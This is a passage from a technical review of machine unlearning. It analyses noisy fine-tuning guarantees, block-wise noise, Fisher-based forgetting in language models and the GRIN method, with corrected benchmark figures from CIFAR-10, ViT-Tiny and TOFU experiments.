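The baseline is one-shot output noise, which clips the weight vector to length at most C₀ and adds Gaussian noise once. For C₀ = 20, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the classical formula with Δ = 2C₀ gives the noise on each weight a standard deviation of about 194, even though the entire weight vector has length at most 20 before the noise is added.

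The table compares this baseline with 30 noisy steps under different settings, all with the same ε and δ and starting weights clipped to length 20. The last column gives the largest possible length of the final weight vector without its noise, which includes what remains of the original weights and the effect of the gradient steps.

| Procedure | Noise per step | Noise in each weight at the end | Length of the rest |
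|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot noise | 194 | 194 | 20 |
| 30 steps, no gradients | 36 | 196 | 20 |
| 30 steps, gradient steps up to 0.67 long | 72 | 392 | 40 |
| 30 steps, gradient steps up to 0.01 long, weight decay of 20% per step | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.075 |
| 30 steps, weights clipped to 20 each time | 16 | 16 | 20 |

Weight decay makes the noise hundreds of times smaller, but it shrinks the rest of the network in the same proportion. With gradient clipping, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise in each weight is at least 9.8 times the length of the entire weight vector without its noise, whatever the step size, weight decay or number of steps. This follows from the condition above, because the bracket is twice the greatest length that the weight vector can have in either run without its noise.

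Model clipping has a better ratio in the table, but it also erases the original weights, in this case by shrinking them. In a network with 20,000 weights, noise of 16 per weight gives the noise vector a length of about 2,200. At the next step, clipping shrinks the whole weight vector, including the noise, by a factor of about 110 to bring its length back to 20. After three such steps, the original weights have shrunk to less than a millionth of their size.

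Keeping the noise small in absolute terms is still useful. Programs commonly initialise a layer with 100 inputs using random weights with a standard deviation of about 0.14. A network whose weights are mostly noise of 0.73 is not far from such a starting point, and further training can probably turn it into a working classifier. Noise of 194 is more than a thousand times larger than the usual starting weights. However, the operator could get the same guarantee and the same proportion of noise without any noisy training by clipping the original weights to length 0.075 and adding noise of about 0.7 once.

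### The noise in the CIFAR-10 run

In their CIFAR-10 run, Koloskova and colleagues added noise of 0.25 per weight at each of 30 steps. The one-shot method adds noise only once, but its value of 194 is nearly 800 times as large.

The proof allows noise that low only if weight decay removes most of the original network. Certifying ε = 1 after 30 steps from weights of length 20 requires each step to shrink the weights by at least 18%, even if the gradient steps have almost no length. The original weights would then shrink to about 0.2% of their starting size.

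The settings of the actual run do not seem to justify noise of 0.25. With those settings, the closed formula of Koloskova and colleagues gives about 4. That formula is looser than necessary, but Dolgova and Stich's formula for the lowest noise that the proof can certify, over any number of steps, still gives about 1.7. Either the experiment's accounting differs from the corrected theorem, or the run's guarantee is weaker than ε = 1. In the second case, the proof would give an ε of roughly 8 at best, which allows one probability to be about 3,000 times the other. Dolgova and Stich note that their lower limit applies only to this method of proof, so a better analysis might still certify less noise.

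### The experiments

Koloskova and colleagues tested noisy fine-tuning on small networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights. The forget set was 10% of the training data. Since the last stage can continue as long as the operator likes, they compared methods by how many epochs each needed to reach a given accuracy. For CIFAR-10, the targets were between 30% and 50%. Noisy fine-tuning reached 50% in 23 epochs, compared with 30 for retraining.

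They also used a frozen ResNet-18 and scrubbed only the part of the model they trained on top of it. On CIFAR-100, this model reached 60% accuracy after 32 epochs, compared with 34 epochs for retraining. The method therefore saved about 23% in the first case and 6% in the second, far less than the tenfold or greater speed-ups that Zhang and colleagues reported for the Newton step, which had a much weaker guarantee.

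As expected from the ratio in the table, accuracy fell almost to zero during the noisy phase and recovered in the fine-tuning that followed. The frozen layers receive no noise and keep everything they learned, but the guarantee does not cover the data used to train them.

### The comparison with differentially private training

Differentially private training would make scrubbing unnecessary, but in the experiments by Koloskova and colleagues it stayed below 20% accuracy.

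Part of the reason is the size of the forget set. A differential privacy guarantee of ε for one example weakens to mε for a group of m examples. To cover the removal of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 1, ε for each image would have to be 0.0002, which requires a very large amount of noise. Lamri and Maniatakos (2025), in *Fully Decentralized Certified Unlearning*, raise the same objection for models that many computers train together without a central server. Their alternative adds noise only on the computer whose data the model has to forget, and the noise does not grow with the number of deleted examples.

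The amount of noise in noisy fine-tuning depends on the clipping lengths, the step size, the weight decay and the number of steps, but again not on the size of the forget set. An operator can therefore remove 5,000 images with no more noise than one image needs, but removing even one image lowers accuracy just as much.

Repeated deletion requests do not increase ε as long as an attacker sees only the latest model. Each new run makes the result nearly independent of the weights it started from, so the guarantee also holds for data removed by earlier requests. But the network loses its accuracy again each time, so it makes sense to process requests in batches.

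### How much of the original model survives

The guarantee holds for any two starting points, because the first stage clips every weight vector to length C₀. One could be the trained network and the other a set of untrained random weights. If an attacker can barely tell which one a run started from, then starting from the trained network cannot have given the run much of an advantage.

Dolgova and Stich turn this into an inequality. Suppose that noisy fine-tuning of the trained network fails to reach a certain accuracy with probability p. Starting from random weights, the same procedure fails with probability at most

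e^ε · p + 2δ

The fine-tuning without noise does not change this, because it is the same for both runs. If p is 5% and ε is 1, the failure rate from random weights is at most 14%.

The inequality implies that if noisy fine-tuning almost always reaches 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 within 23 epochs at ε = 1, it would usually do so from random weights too. It would then train a model from scratch faster than the retraining did, which took 30 epochs, and the original model would contribute little to the saving in epochs. The saving might instead come from differences in the two procedures' training settings. If the original model does provide the saving, the guarantee is probably weaker than ε = 1. Running noisy fine-tuning from random weights, with everything else unchanged, would help to decide between these explanations.

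Dolgova and Stich conclude that a guarantee for arbitrary starting weights, with a number of steps fixed in advance, is hard to combine with both high accuracy and a real saving over retraining, but they do not claim that it is impossible. If a slightly lower probability of success corresponds to a much shorter training time, the procedure could be faster than retraining without contradicting the inequality. With a large ε, the inequality also allows the original model to help substantially.

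The inequality depends on treating random weights as a possible starting point, which the definition of forgetting does not require. The definition only compares the original network with one retrained on the retained data, and the two may be much less than 2C₀ apart. A guarantee covering only such pairs could require less noise and preserve more of the original network. That matters most for larger networks, some of which do not recover their accuracy after noisy fine-tuning.

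## Block-wise noise: why certified forgetting destroys accuracy, and a partial remedy

A network does not always recover its accuracy after noisy fine-tuning. Dolgova and Stich applied the method to ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% once the noisy steps began, and 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it. They attribute the damage to the method adding noise to every weight at once and to its proof covering starting points that never occur in practice.

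Block-wise noisy fine-tuning adds noise to one part of the weight space at a time and replaces the worst-case distance between starting points with an estimate. This variant recovers far more accuracy, but in the deep-network experiments its guarantee is so weak that it rules out very little.

### How the damage grows with the number of weights

Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each of d weights forms a vector of length about σ√d. Koloskova and colleagues used σ = 0.25 in their CIFAR-10 run. At that value, the length is about 35 for a network with 20,000 weights and about 830 for a ResNet-18 with 11 million.

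The guarantee doesn't depend on d, so for the same clipping length, a large network needs no more noise per weight than a small one. But if the whole weight vector has length 20, a typical weight is about 0.14 in the small network and 0.006 in the ResNet-18. Noise of 0.25 is then about twice the size of a typical weight in the small network and about 40 times the size of one in the ResNet-18.

The length of the noise vector is only a rough guide to the damage. In the quadratic approximation used for Fisher forgetting, the loss rises by ½σ² times the sum of the curvatures over all weights, so weights that hardly affect the output add little. Noisy fine-tuning can't limit the damage by concentrating noise in those weights, because it adds the same amount of noise to every weight.

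A certified model can be accurate even when it has many weights. The single noisy Newton step in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* preserves accuracy in certain models with about as many weights as training examples. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* bounds the expected distance from the retrained weights by √(r² + σ²d), where r is the error left after the Newton steps, σ is the scale of the noise, and d is the number of weights. Because σ is proportional to r, a few more steps can make σ²d small even when d is large. That result covers linear models with convex losses. For deep networks, nobody has a procedure that provably gets close to the retrained weights before adding the noise.

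### The smallest noise that the proof allows

Dolgova and Stich work out the least noise per step with which Koloskova and colleagues' proof can certify noisy fine-tuning. Let C₀ be the clipping length for the starting weights, C₁ the clipping length for gradients, γ the step size and λ the weight decay. If λC₀ is less than C₁, then

σ² ≥ γ(2 − γλ) · (2q/E) · (2 − λC₀/C₁) · C₀C₁

and otherwise

σ² > γ(2 − γλ) · (2q/E) · C₁²/λ

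Here E is the largest Rényi divergence of order q that the guarantee permits. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the best choice is q = 24.5 and E = 0.51.

Suppose C₀ = 20, C₁ = 1, γ = 0.01 and there is no weight decay. The bound gives σ of about 8.8, and reaching it takes 2,000 steps. Each gradient step is at most 0.01 long, while the noise in the same direction has a standard deviation of 8.8. The noise is therefore much larger than the training signal even along the gradient, and it is also added in millions of other directions.

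More steps can't get below the bound, because it holds for any number of them, although it limits only this method of proof.

### Why protecting every starting point leaves little to save

The second cause of the damage is the requirement that the guarantee hold for any two sets of starting weights. The previous section gave the inequality that follows from it. Dolgova and Stich use that inequality to argue that such a procedure can't both preserve accuracy and be faster than retraining:

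1. Noisy fine-tuning from any two starting points gives nearly the same distribution of results.
2. The operator fixes the number of steps, T, without looking at the weights.
3. Starting from the trained network, T steps usually reach the target accuracy.
4. Starting from random weights, T steps must then reach it almost as often.
5. Those steps use only the retained data, so they are a form of retraining.
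6. Retraining therefore takes about T steps or fewer, and the procedure saves nothing.

The argument also holds if the number of steps isn't fixed. If an operator instead kept fine-tuning without noise until the accuracy was high enough, the number of steps needed would have nearly the same distribution for trained and random starting weights.

The procedure could still save time if training to a slightly lower reliability takes far fewer steps, but the option of retraining twice limits that saving. If ε = 1 and the procedure fails 5% of the time when started from the trained network, two independent runs from random weights would both fail at most 1.8% of the time. An operator who can measure accuracy could keep the better run, and so retrain in 2T steps with more than 95% reliability. In this example, noisy fine-tuning is therefore at most twice as fast as the best retraining procedure.

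The argument weakens quickly as ε grows. With the same 5% failure rate, the bound on failures from random weights exceeds 100% at ε = 3, so the inequality no longer limits anything. Dolgova and Stich report ViT-Tiny results at ε between 30 and 90. At ε = 30, the inequality sets a limit only if the procedure fails less than once in ten trillion runs. Their argument explains why strict guarantees for every starting point reduce accuracy so much, but it doesn't constrain the ViT-Tiny experiments.

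### Noise in one block at a time

In the first remedy, the operator divides the weight space into k orthogonal subspaces, called blocks, and runs noisy fine-tuning in one block at a time while freezing the rest. After the last block, ordinary fine-tuning updates all the weights together.

A block can be a group of layers, a random selection of weights or a set of random directions within each layer. Random directions take the most memory because a layer whose weight matrix has m rows needs an extra matrix with m² entries.

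With σ = 0.25 and 11 million weights, splitting the weights into ten blocks reduces the length of the noise vector added at one time from 830 to about 260. The total noise is no smaller, because adding independent noise of size σ to each block in turn produces the same noise distribution as adding it to all the weights at once. With the same number of steps per block, any benefit has to come from the gradient steps between these additions, when part of the network is still intact and can guide the training of the noisy part.

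The privacy costs of the blocks add up as Rényi divergences:

ε = E₁ + E₂ + … + E_k + ln(1/δ)/(q − 1)

The last term converts the total into a pair (ε,δ) and is added only once. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, it is 0.49, which leaves 0.51 for the blocks, or 0.051 each if there are ten. Converting each block separately and adding the results would give an ε of about 5.4 for the same noise.

A tenth of the budget would normally require √10 times as much noise. But if the original and retrained weights differ about equally in every block, the distance within each block is only 1/√10 of the total. The two factors cancel, so σ stays the same. The operator also has to clip the gradients in each block to C₁/√10. This method takes ten times as many noisy steps, although each one updates only a tenth of the directions.

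In early experiments on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, Dolgova and Stich deleted a random 10% of the training data and compared two, four and ten blocks. More blocks reduced the initial loss of accuracy. Later results for ViT-Tiny on CIFAR-10 at ε = 30 show no such trend.

| Blocks | Lowest accuracy | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Seconds for the noisy steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.8% | 88.5% | 1.5 |
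| 4 | 20.6% | 89.3% | 2.0 |
| 8 | 24.3% | 89.0% | 4.0 |
| 16 | 13.9% | 88.5% | 9.0 |
| 32 | 13.5% | 88.7% | 24.6 |

Accuracy still collapses during the noisy steps, but unlike with standard noisy fine-tuning, the network recovers afterwards, in roughly 90 seconds of fine-tuning without noise. The choice of blocks made little difference. At ε = 50, with two, four or eight blocks, all three ways of forming them gave a final accuracy between 89.5% and 90.0%.

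Raising ε reduces the drop in accuracy much more reliably than adding blocks. With two blocks, the lowest accuracy was 39% at ε = 50, 52% at ε = 70 and 58% at ε = 90. All three values of ε give weak guarantees. Even at ε = 30, with δ = 0.00001, the KL divergence between the two possible noise distributions is about 9 nats. An attacker who knew the centres of both could tell which one a single noisy result came from 98% of the time.

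### Replacing the clipping length with an estimated distance

For the second remedy, Dolgova and Stich drop the initial clipping and replace C₀ in the noise formula with Δ(ρ)/2. Δ(ρ) is the smallest value that the distance between the original and retrained networks exceeds with probability at most ρ. They train both networks with the same seed and, as far as possible, the same sequence of data.

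How much this helps depends on Δ(ρ). When weight decay is weak and C₀ is 20, the minimum noise variance falls by a factor of about 800 if Δ(ρ) is 0.05, but only by a factor of four if Δ(ρ) is 10.

The first version of the paper set the distance for CIFAR-10 to 0.01 for random deletion and 0.05 for a whole class, because a membership inference attack detected no trace of the forget set at those values. The resulting guarantees for the ResNet-18 were ε = 5 and ε = 10. A certificate is meant to cover attacks that nobody has tried, so the result of one attack is a poor basis for it. The revised version estimates the distance from pairs of training runs and gives ε = 165,000 for the ResNet-18.

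The test accuracies for deleting a class are the same in both versions, so apparently only the certificate changed. Dolgova and Stich prove that if the true distance is m times the assumed one, the same run still has a guarantee, but with a larger ε. For δ = 0.00001, a run certified at ε = 1 has an ε of 2 if the true distance was twice the assumed one, 12 if it was ten times and about 300 if it was a hundred times. By this rule, an increase in ε from 10 to 165,000 corresponds to a distance about 270 times the one first assumed.

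An ε of 165,000 lies between the values for Fisher forgetting on 100 Lacuna-10 photographs and on a CIFAR-10 class. Noise this small relative to the distance gives no useful protection against an attacker who knows both sets of weights.

The ViT-Tiny guarantees are much stronger, though still weak. Both ViT-Tiny training runs started from the same pretrained checkpoint, which may have kept their weights closer together, as pretraining did in the Fisher experiments.

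### What ten pairs of training runs can certify

To estimate the distance, Dolgova and Stich train ten pairs of networks before any deletion request arrives. In each pair, one network trains on the full dataset. The other trains on the same dataset with a random 10% of the examples, or a randomly chosen class, replaced by retained examples. They combine the ten distances into one estimate.

Even if that estimate is the largest of the ten distances, ten pairs are too few to rule out, at 95% confidence, a 26% probability ρ that a future pair is further apart. The guarantee can fail whenever that happens, so an unconditional certificate would have to add ρ to δ. Dolgova and Stich instead make the certificate conditional on the distance being within the estimate. Showing that ρ is below 0.00001 at the same confidence would take about 300,000 pairs without a single larger distance.

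The ten pairs also use randomly sampled forget sets, whereas the formal definition covers every forget set. Deletion requests can come disproportionately from one kind of user. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) finds that existing certified methods add excessive noise for such biased forget sets, which severely lowers accuracy. An estimate based on random deletions could instead lead to too little noise, because a biased forget set may move the weights further than the estimate allows.

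Measuring the distance for the actual request wouldn't solve the problem, because it would require the retrained network and make the noise level depend on the forget set. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* explains that this doesn't give a valid certificate because retraining has no access to the forget set and so can't choose a matching noise level. The noise level could then reveal what the operator deleted, even if the noise hid the shift in the weights.

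A large safety margin on the distance estimate isn't practical either. On ViT-Tiny with two blocks, final accuracy stayed high with overestimates of up to about 30% but fell with larger ones.

In simpler models, a proven bound can replace the estimate. For a convex loss with an L2 penalty of strength μ, *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* proves that the distance is at most (s/μ) · π. Here s is the share of the data to be deleted, and π is the length of the forget set's gradient at the retrained weights, including the penalty's contribution. The distance is small if the retrained model predicts the deleted examples well. Dolgova and Stich list similar results for some shallow networks, but a bound for arbitrary deep networks is still an open problem.

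An operator may be able to reduce the distance between paired networks during the original training. In the calibration runs, this distance was often still small when the networks' accuracy was already high, so Dolgova and Stich suggest saving checkpoints and starting the forgetting from one of them. On MNIST, changing the learning rate also changed the distance noticeably, while final accuracy stayed similar.

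### Deleting a class from CIFAR-10

To compare methods, Dolgova and Stich deleted class 5 of CIFAR-10, the dogs, from a ResNet-18. The baselines include influence unlearning, which takes a Newton-type step; SalUN, which changes only the weights with large gradients on the forget set; and ℓ1-sparse, which fine-tunes the network with a penalty that pushes weights toward zero.

The published test accuracies are not directly comparable. Dogs make up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images, so a network that recognises no dogs can score at most 90% on the full test set. SalUN recognised none of the dogs in the forget set, yet its published test accuracy is 95.1%. The baselines' scores evidently exclude dogs, while the scores for retraining and the block-wise method are consistent with the full test set. Dividing the latter two scores by 0.9, as in the fourth column, makes them comparable with the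 baselines' scores.

| Method | Forget-set accuracy | Published test accuracy | Test accuracy without dogs | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.0% | 86.1% | 95.7% | 46.4 |
| Further training on retained data | 52.6% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 2.6 |
| Raising the loss on the forget set | 5.9% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 0.15 |
| Influence unlearning | 1.0% | 93.4% | 93.4% | 0.5 |
| SalUN | 0.0% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 2.8 |
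| ℓ1-sparse | 0.0% | 89.1% | 89.1% | 2.6 |
| Block-wise noisy fine-tuning | 0.0% | 83.4% | 92.6% | 0.85 |

The published figures put the block-wise method 12 points behind SalUN, but the corrected gap is 2.5 points. The correction also removes SalUN's apparent 9-point lead over retraining. The block-wise method runs about 55 times as fast as retraining and loses about 3 points of test accuracy. Its accuracy on the retained training images was 96.2%, compared with 100% after retraining.

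The time in the table excludes calibration. Calibrating with ten pairs requires 20 full training runs, or about 15 hours at 46 minutes each, so the method starts to save time after about 20 deletion requests.

Dolgova and Stich repeated the experiment for each of the ten classes. On the full test set, the block-wise networks averaged 83.6% and the retrained ones 85.3%, a smaller gap than for the dogs alone. (The paper prints the first average as 83.79%, but its ten entries give 83.59%. It also lists 84.3% for the dogs in this second set of results.)

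Every method's score on the membership inference attack almost exactly equals its error rate on the forget set. The attack therefore adds nothing to the accuracy test here, and the block-wise method's perfect score is weak evidence of forgetting.

The block-wise method's advantage over standard noisy fine-tuning is clearest when both delete a class from a network with 4.4 million weights trained on MNIST. At ε = 75, test accuracy was 14.2% with standard noisy fine-tuning, 88.1% with the block-wise method and 89.3% with retraining. At ε = 90, the standard method reached 34.8% and the block-wise method 88.5%. Both methods used the estimated distance, so the difference comes from working in blocks. In the first version of the paper, which assumed a distance of 0.02, the two methods were much closer, with 88.2% and 89.4% at ε = 3.

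## Fisher scores and noise in language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Current models have billions of weights, and the forget set may be a few documents, one person's details or a body of facts. Retraining is usually too expensive. *Second-Order Information Matters* (Gu, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) cites 82,432 GPU-hours for training a Llama model with 7 billion weights, which is more than nine years on a single GPU.

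The parts of the earlier methods that work one weight at a time still work at the scale of language models. One pass through the data gives every weight a Fisher score, and adding Gaussian noise to selected weights takes very little time. However, the methods lose their guarantees at this scale. The information bound still requires the retrained weights, and the 5,000 nats in the earlier example of a million-weight network would become 35 million nats with 7 billion weights. Certified methods need noise that already ruins much smaller networks, and the noise vector gets longer as the number of weights grows. None of the methods below is certified.

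### Fisher steps and Fisher noise

Gu and colleagues split the original Fisher method into two algorithms for language models with up to 2.7 billion weights. Fisher Removal takes a Newton step, as certified removal does, but adds no noise. It uses F, the Fisher matrix on the retained data, as the curvature, and its step size is adjustable. Fisher Forgetting adds noise without taking a step, and scales the noise by F^(−1/4), as in Golatkar and colleagues' formula for deep networks.

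Since the full matrix is far too large, Gu and colleagues keep only 48-by-48 blocks along the diagonal and estimate the inverse from 1,024 gradients. They compute the gradients with the true tokens rather than tokens sampled from the model, so this is an empirical Fisher.

Their estimate of the Fisher matrix F starts from the identity matrix and adds the averaged products of gradients. In a network this large, the squared gradient of a typical weight is far below 1, so F probably stays close to the identity. If so, Fisher Forgetting gives nearly every weight the same noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.006 at their settings. The forget set determines only how many times the algorithm adds noise.

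The tests compared both methods with retrained models. Retraining was practical because the forget set came from fine-tuning data, so only the fine-tuning had to be repeated. The tests measured forgetting by exposure, which is based on how a text's probability under the model ranks against those of 1,000 other texts. Exposure falls by one bit each time the text's rank number doubles. The table gives the changes for GPT-Neo 2.7B on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, after one and two rounds of forgetting 128 passages.

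| | Accuracy, one round | Exposure, one round | Accuracy, two rounds | Exposure, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | −0.9 points | −1.10 bits | +1.3 points | −1.24 bits |
| Raising the loss on the forget set | +2.0 | −0.41 | −59.6 | −1.76 |
| Fisher Removal | −3.0 | −1.10 | −56.8 | −3.01 |
| Fisher Forgetting | −1.1 | −0.05 | −2.4 | −0.06 |

After one round, Fisher Removal matched the retrained model's exposure and lost about two more points of accuracy. The second round made the model unusable. Fisher Forgetting preserved accuracy but reduced exposure only about 5% as much as retraining did.

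On another dataset, Piqa, Fisher Removal lowered exposure more than retraining in every case, which Gu and colleagues count as a better result. With OPT-125M, a smaller model, Fisher Removal lowered exposure by 4.84 bits and accuracy by 5.6 points, while retraining lowered exposure by 0.02 bits. Since retraining barely changed the exposure, there was almost nothing to forget, and the extra reduction is damage to the model or a Streisand effect.

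In a second experiment, Gu and colleagues tested whether models still reproduced their training data. They trained small models on medical transcripts or on emails from the energy company Enron, then prompted them with the first ten tokens of 128 texts. On the medical data, GPT-Neo reproduced 16 of the texts before forgetting, 4 after Fisher Removal, 8 after Fisher Forgetting and none after retraining. Raising the loss on the forget set also left 8, and took 4 seconds instead of 26 minutes. They report no accuracy figures for this experiment.

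Gu and colleagues suggest that the remaining texts were hard to remove because other transcripts contain nearly the same phrases. That can't be the whole explanation, since the retrained model was also trained on those other transcripts and recited none of the 128 texts. Testing for recitation is also limited, because a model can stop reciting a text and still retain information about it.

The reported KL divergences from the retrained weights are 425 for Fisher Removal and 4,174 for Fisher Forgetting. These appear to compare histograms of the last layer's weights. Shuffling the weights within a layer would ruin a network without changing the layer's histogram, so these figures can't replace the information bound.

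### Fisher weights in low-rank adapters

Updating billions of weights takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix W and trains only an added product BA of two thin matrices. Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, found that ordinary adapters either forgot too little or damaged the model. Their remedy uses Fisher scores to choose the adapter's starting values:

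1. Divide each weight's empirical Fisher score on the forget set by its score on the retained data.
2. Combine these ratios into one importance value for each row of W.
3. Find the product BA that best approximates W, with errors in important rows counting more.
4. Put BA in the adapter and freeze the remainder, W − BA. The model's outputs don't change at this stage.
5. Train only the adapter to forget.

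The adapter therefore starts with the part of the matrix that seems most specific to the forget set. For step 5, Cha and colleagues replace the usual method of raising the loss, which has no upper limit, with a bounded loss for each token:

1 + p(true token) − p(most likely other token)

If the true token has probability 0.90 and the best alternative 0.05, this loss is 1.85. It falls to 0.15 when the two probabilities swap.

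Each forget set held 32 passages from the Pile, the text collection used to pretrain GPT-Neo. The retained data were Wikipedia articles, so the scores measure how much each weight matters for Wikipedia, not for everything else the model learned. The table gives results for GPT-Neo 1.3B. Token accuracy is the share of tokens in the forgotten passages that the model predicts correctly. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about ordinary text, and lower is better.

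| | Epochs | Token accuracy, forget set | Reasoning accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 92.2% | 49.8% | 11.5 |
| Bounded loss, all weights | 7.6 | 30.4% | 48.4% | 11.0 |
| Bounded loss, ordinary adapters | 20.0 | 44.6% | 47.1% | 14.9 |
| Bounded loss, Fisher adapters | 13.0 | 29.6% | 48.3% | 14.7 |
| Raising the loss, ordinary adapters | 19.3 | 31.4% | 45.0% | 31.8 |
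| Raising the loss, Fisher adapters | 7.8 | 23.2% | 44.2% | 54.5 |

With the bounded loss, starting the adapters from Fisher scores made them forget more in fewer epochs, with a smaller drop in reasoning accuracy. Training all the weights with the same loss was even faster and kept perplexity lower, so the main benefit of the adapters is that they train only 0.8% as many weights. With the unbounded loss, the Fisher starting point sped up both the forgetting and the damage.

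Cha and colleagues had no retrained model in this experiment, and instead stopped training once two memorisation scores fell below their values on text the model had never seen. This is a sensible substitute, but it can't distinguish removed knowledge from suppressed output. The bounded loss trains the model to give some other token a higher probability than the true one. If the true token always ranked second, token accuracy would be zero even though the model still ranked it above almost every alternative.

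### A benchmark with a retrained model

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) makes it practical to compare forgetting with retraining by using 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. A tester fine-tunes a model on all the authors, then makes it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Since the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them in pretraining, so fine-tuning the original pretrained model on only the remaining authors gives a proper retrained model.

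TOFU measures forgetting by how probable wrong answers are under a model, relative to the right one. A statistical test compares the distribution of these ratios with the retrained model's, and the test's p-value is the forget quality. A value near 1 means the test detects no difference between the two distributions.

In some of Cha and colleagues' runs on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, forget quality peaked and then fell as training continued. They liken this to the Streisand effect. Without a retrained model for comparison, an operator wouldn't know when to stop.

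ROUGE can also score answers, by measuring their word overlap with the correct ones. The table combines results for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, with 10% of the authors forgotten. The first and last two rows come from *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection* (Anjarlekar and Pombra, 2026), and the others from McKinney and colleagues. The SOUL method uses diagonal curvature.

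| | Forgotten authors | Retained authors | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Retrained model | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Gauss–Newton step | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SOUL | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Gradient-ratio selection, no noise | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Gradient-ratio selection with noise (GRIN) | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

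The retrained model still scores 0.41 on authors it was not trained on, probably because its guesses are in the right style and repeat words from the question, so a score near zero is too low. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) interprets scores far below the retrained model's as a sign that the answers are mostly nonsense, and SOUL did answer some of these questions with strings of Cyrillic characters.

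The Gauss–Newton step nearly halved the score on retained authors. Its overall utility score was still close to the retrained model's, but that score combines nine measures, so much of the loss doesn't show. Despite the step's high forget quality, the model could still produce nonsense. After forgetting 5% of the authors, it answered a question about one of them, Hina Ameen, by repeating "Hina" over and over.

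### GRIN: noise before fine-tuning

Anjarlekar and Pombra's method, GRIN, ranks weights by a ratio of gradients, much as selective synaptic dampening does with Fisher scores, but then adds noise and retrains the selected weights:

1. Compute the average gradients G_f on the forget set and G_r on the retained data.
2. Give each weight the score |G_f| / (|G_r| + ε), where ε is the 5th percentile of |G_r| and prevents division by values near zero.
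3. Select the highest-scoring weights. The experiments tried shares from 20% to 80% of the network.
4. Add Gaussian noise to the selected weights, with a variance between 0.0001 and 0.01.
5. Fine-tune only those weights with any forgetting loss.

The ratio uses average gradients instead of squared ones. At an exact minimum of the training loss, the gradients on the forget set and the retained data would cancel for every weight, so |G_r| would be a fixed multiple of |G_f| and the score would rank weights by |G_f| alone. The fine-tuned model was evidently not at such a minimum, because selecting weights by |G_f| alone gave worse results on both the forgotten and the retained authors.

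GRIN adds noise to speed up forgetting, not to hide information. Anjarlekar and Pombra argue that a well-trained model has small gradients, which slow down forgetting, and that noise makes them larger. The noise couldn't support a guarantee of forgetting, because the fine-tuning afterwards uses the forget set again and can put information about it back into the weights.

In the main TOFU experiment, the fine-tuning loss trained the model to refuse questions about the forgotten authors. Keyword accuracy, which checks whether the answers contain the key facts, fell from 0.948 to 0.015 on those authors, while ROUGE-L on the retained authors fell from 0.982 to 0.956. Without noise, the two scores were 0.016 and 0.956. The difference in keyword accuracy amounts to less than one of the 400 questions about forgotten authors, so the noise made no visible difference to GRIN here. Noise helped more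 when the method fine-tuned every weight, reducing keyword accuracy on the forgotten authors from 0.027 to 0.017.

With two other forgetting losses, noise didn't improve forgetting at all:

| Forgetting loss | Keyword accuracy, forgotten authors: without noise | With noise | ROUGE-L, retained authors: without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| Raising the loss on the forget set, with training on retained data | 0.570 | 0.577 | 0.840 | 0.842 |
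| Negative preference optimisation | 0.070 | 0.120 | 0.520 | 0.550 |

Negative preference optimisation trains the model to avoid its old answers. With this method, adding noise left the model knowing more about the authors it was meant to forget and performing slightly better on the retained ones, so the noise mainly shifted the balance from forgetting towards retention. Most of GRIN's success in the main experiment seems to come from the refusal training and the choice of weights.

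Anjarlekar and Pombra didn't compare GRIN with a retrained model, although TOFU makes this possible. In an example from McKinney and colleagues, a retrained model is asked which genre Hina Ameen writes in and makes up an answer, horror, when the correct one is geology. GRIN's model declines to answer such questions, so someone who asked about all 200 authors could identify the forgotten ones by the refusals.

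Another of their measures, keyword confidence, suggests that much of the knowledge is still there. It is the probability the model assigns to the key words of the correct answer, averaged on a logarithmic scale. For the forgotten authors it fell only from 0.971 to 0.948, while keyword accuracy fell almost to zero. The model had stopped giving the facts in its answers but still assigned them a high probability when tested on the correct text. A retrained model might also score fairly high, because some keywords can be guessed from the question, so without that comparison we can't tell how much of the 0.948 comes from memory. Negative preference optimisation brought confidence down to 0.47, but with the much larger loss of accuracy shown in the table.

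GRIN was also tested on material that couldn't be traced to a clear set of training examples. On multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks, it lowered accuracy from 45% to 26%, close to guessing, while accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 58.5% to 57.7%. Without noise, the figures were 28% and 57.0%, so noise helped slightly on both tests. These accuracies can't show whether the knowledge is gone or the model has merely learned to choose badly, and there was no retrained model for comparison.

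Performance fell much further when the goal was to stop the same model, Zephyr-7B, from producing toxic text. GRIN reduced the share of toxic responses from 3.3% to zero, but perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 9.8 to 43.3. Selecting weights at random also eliminated the toxic responses and raised perplexity only to 30.

### Other Fisher-based methods from 2026

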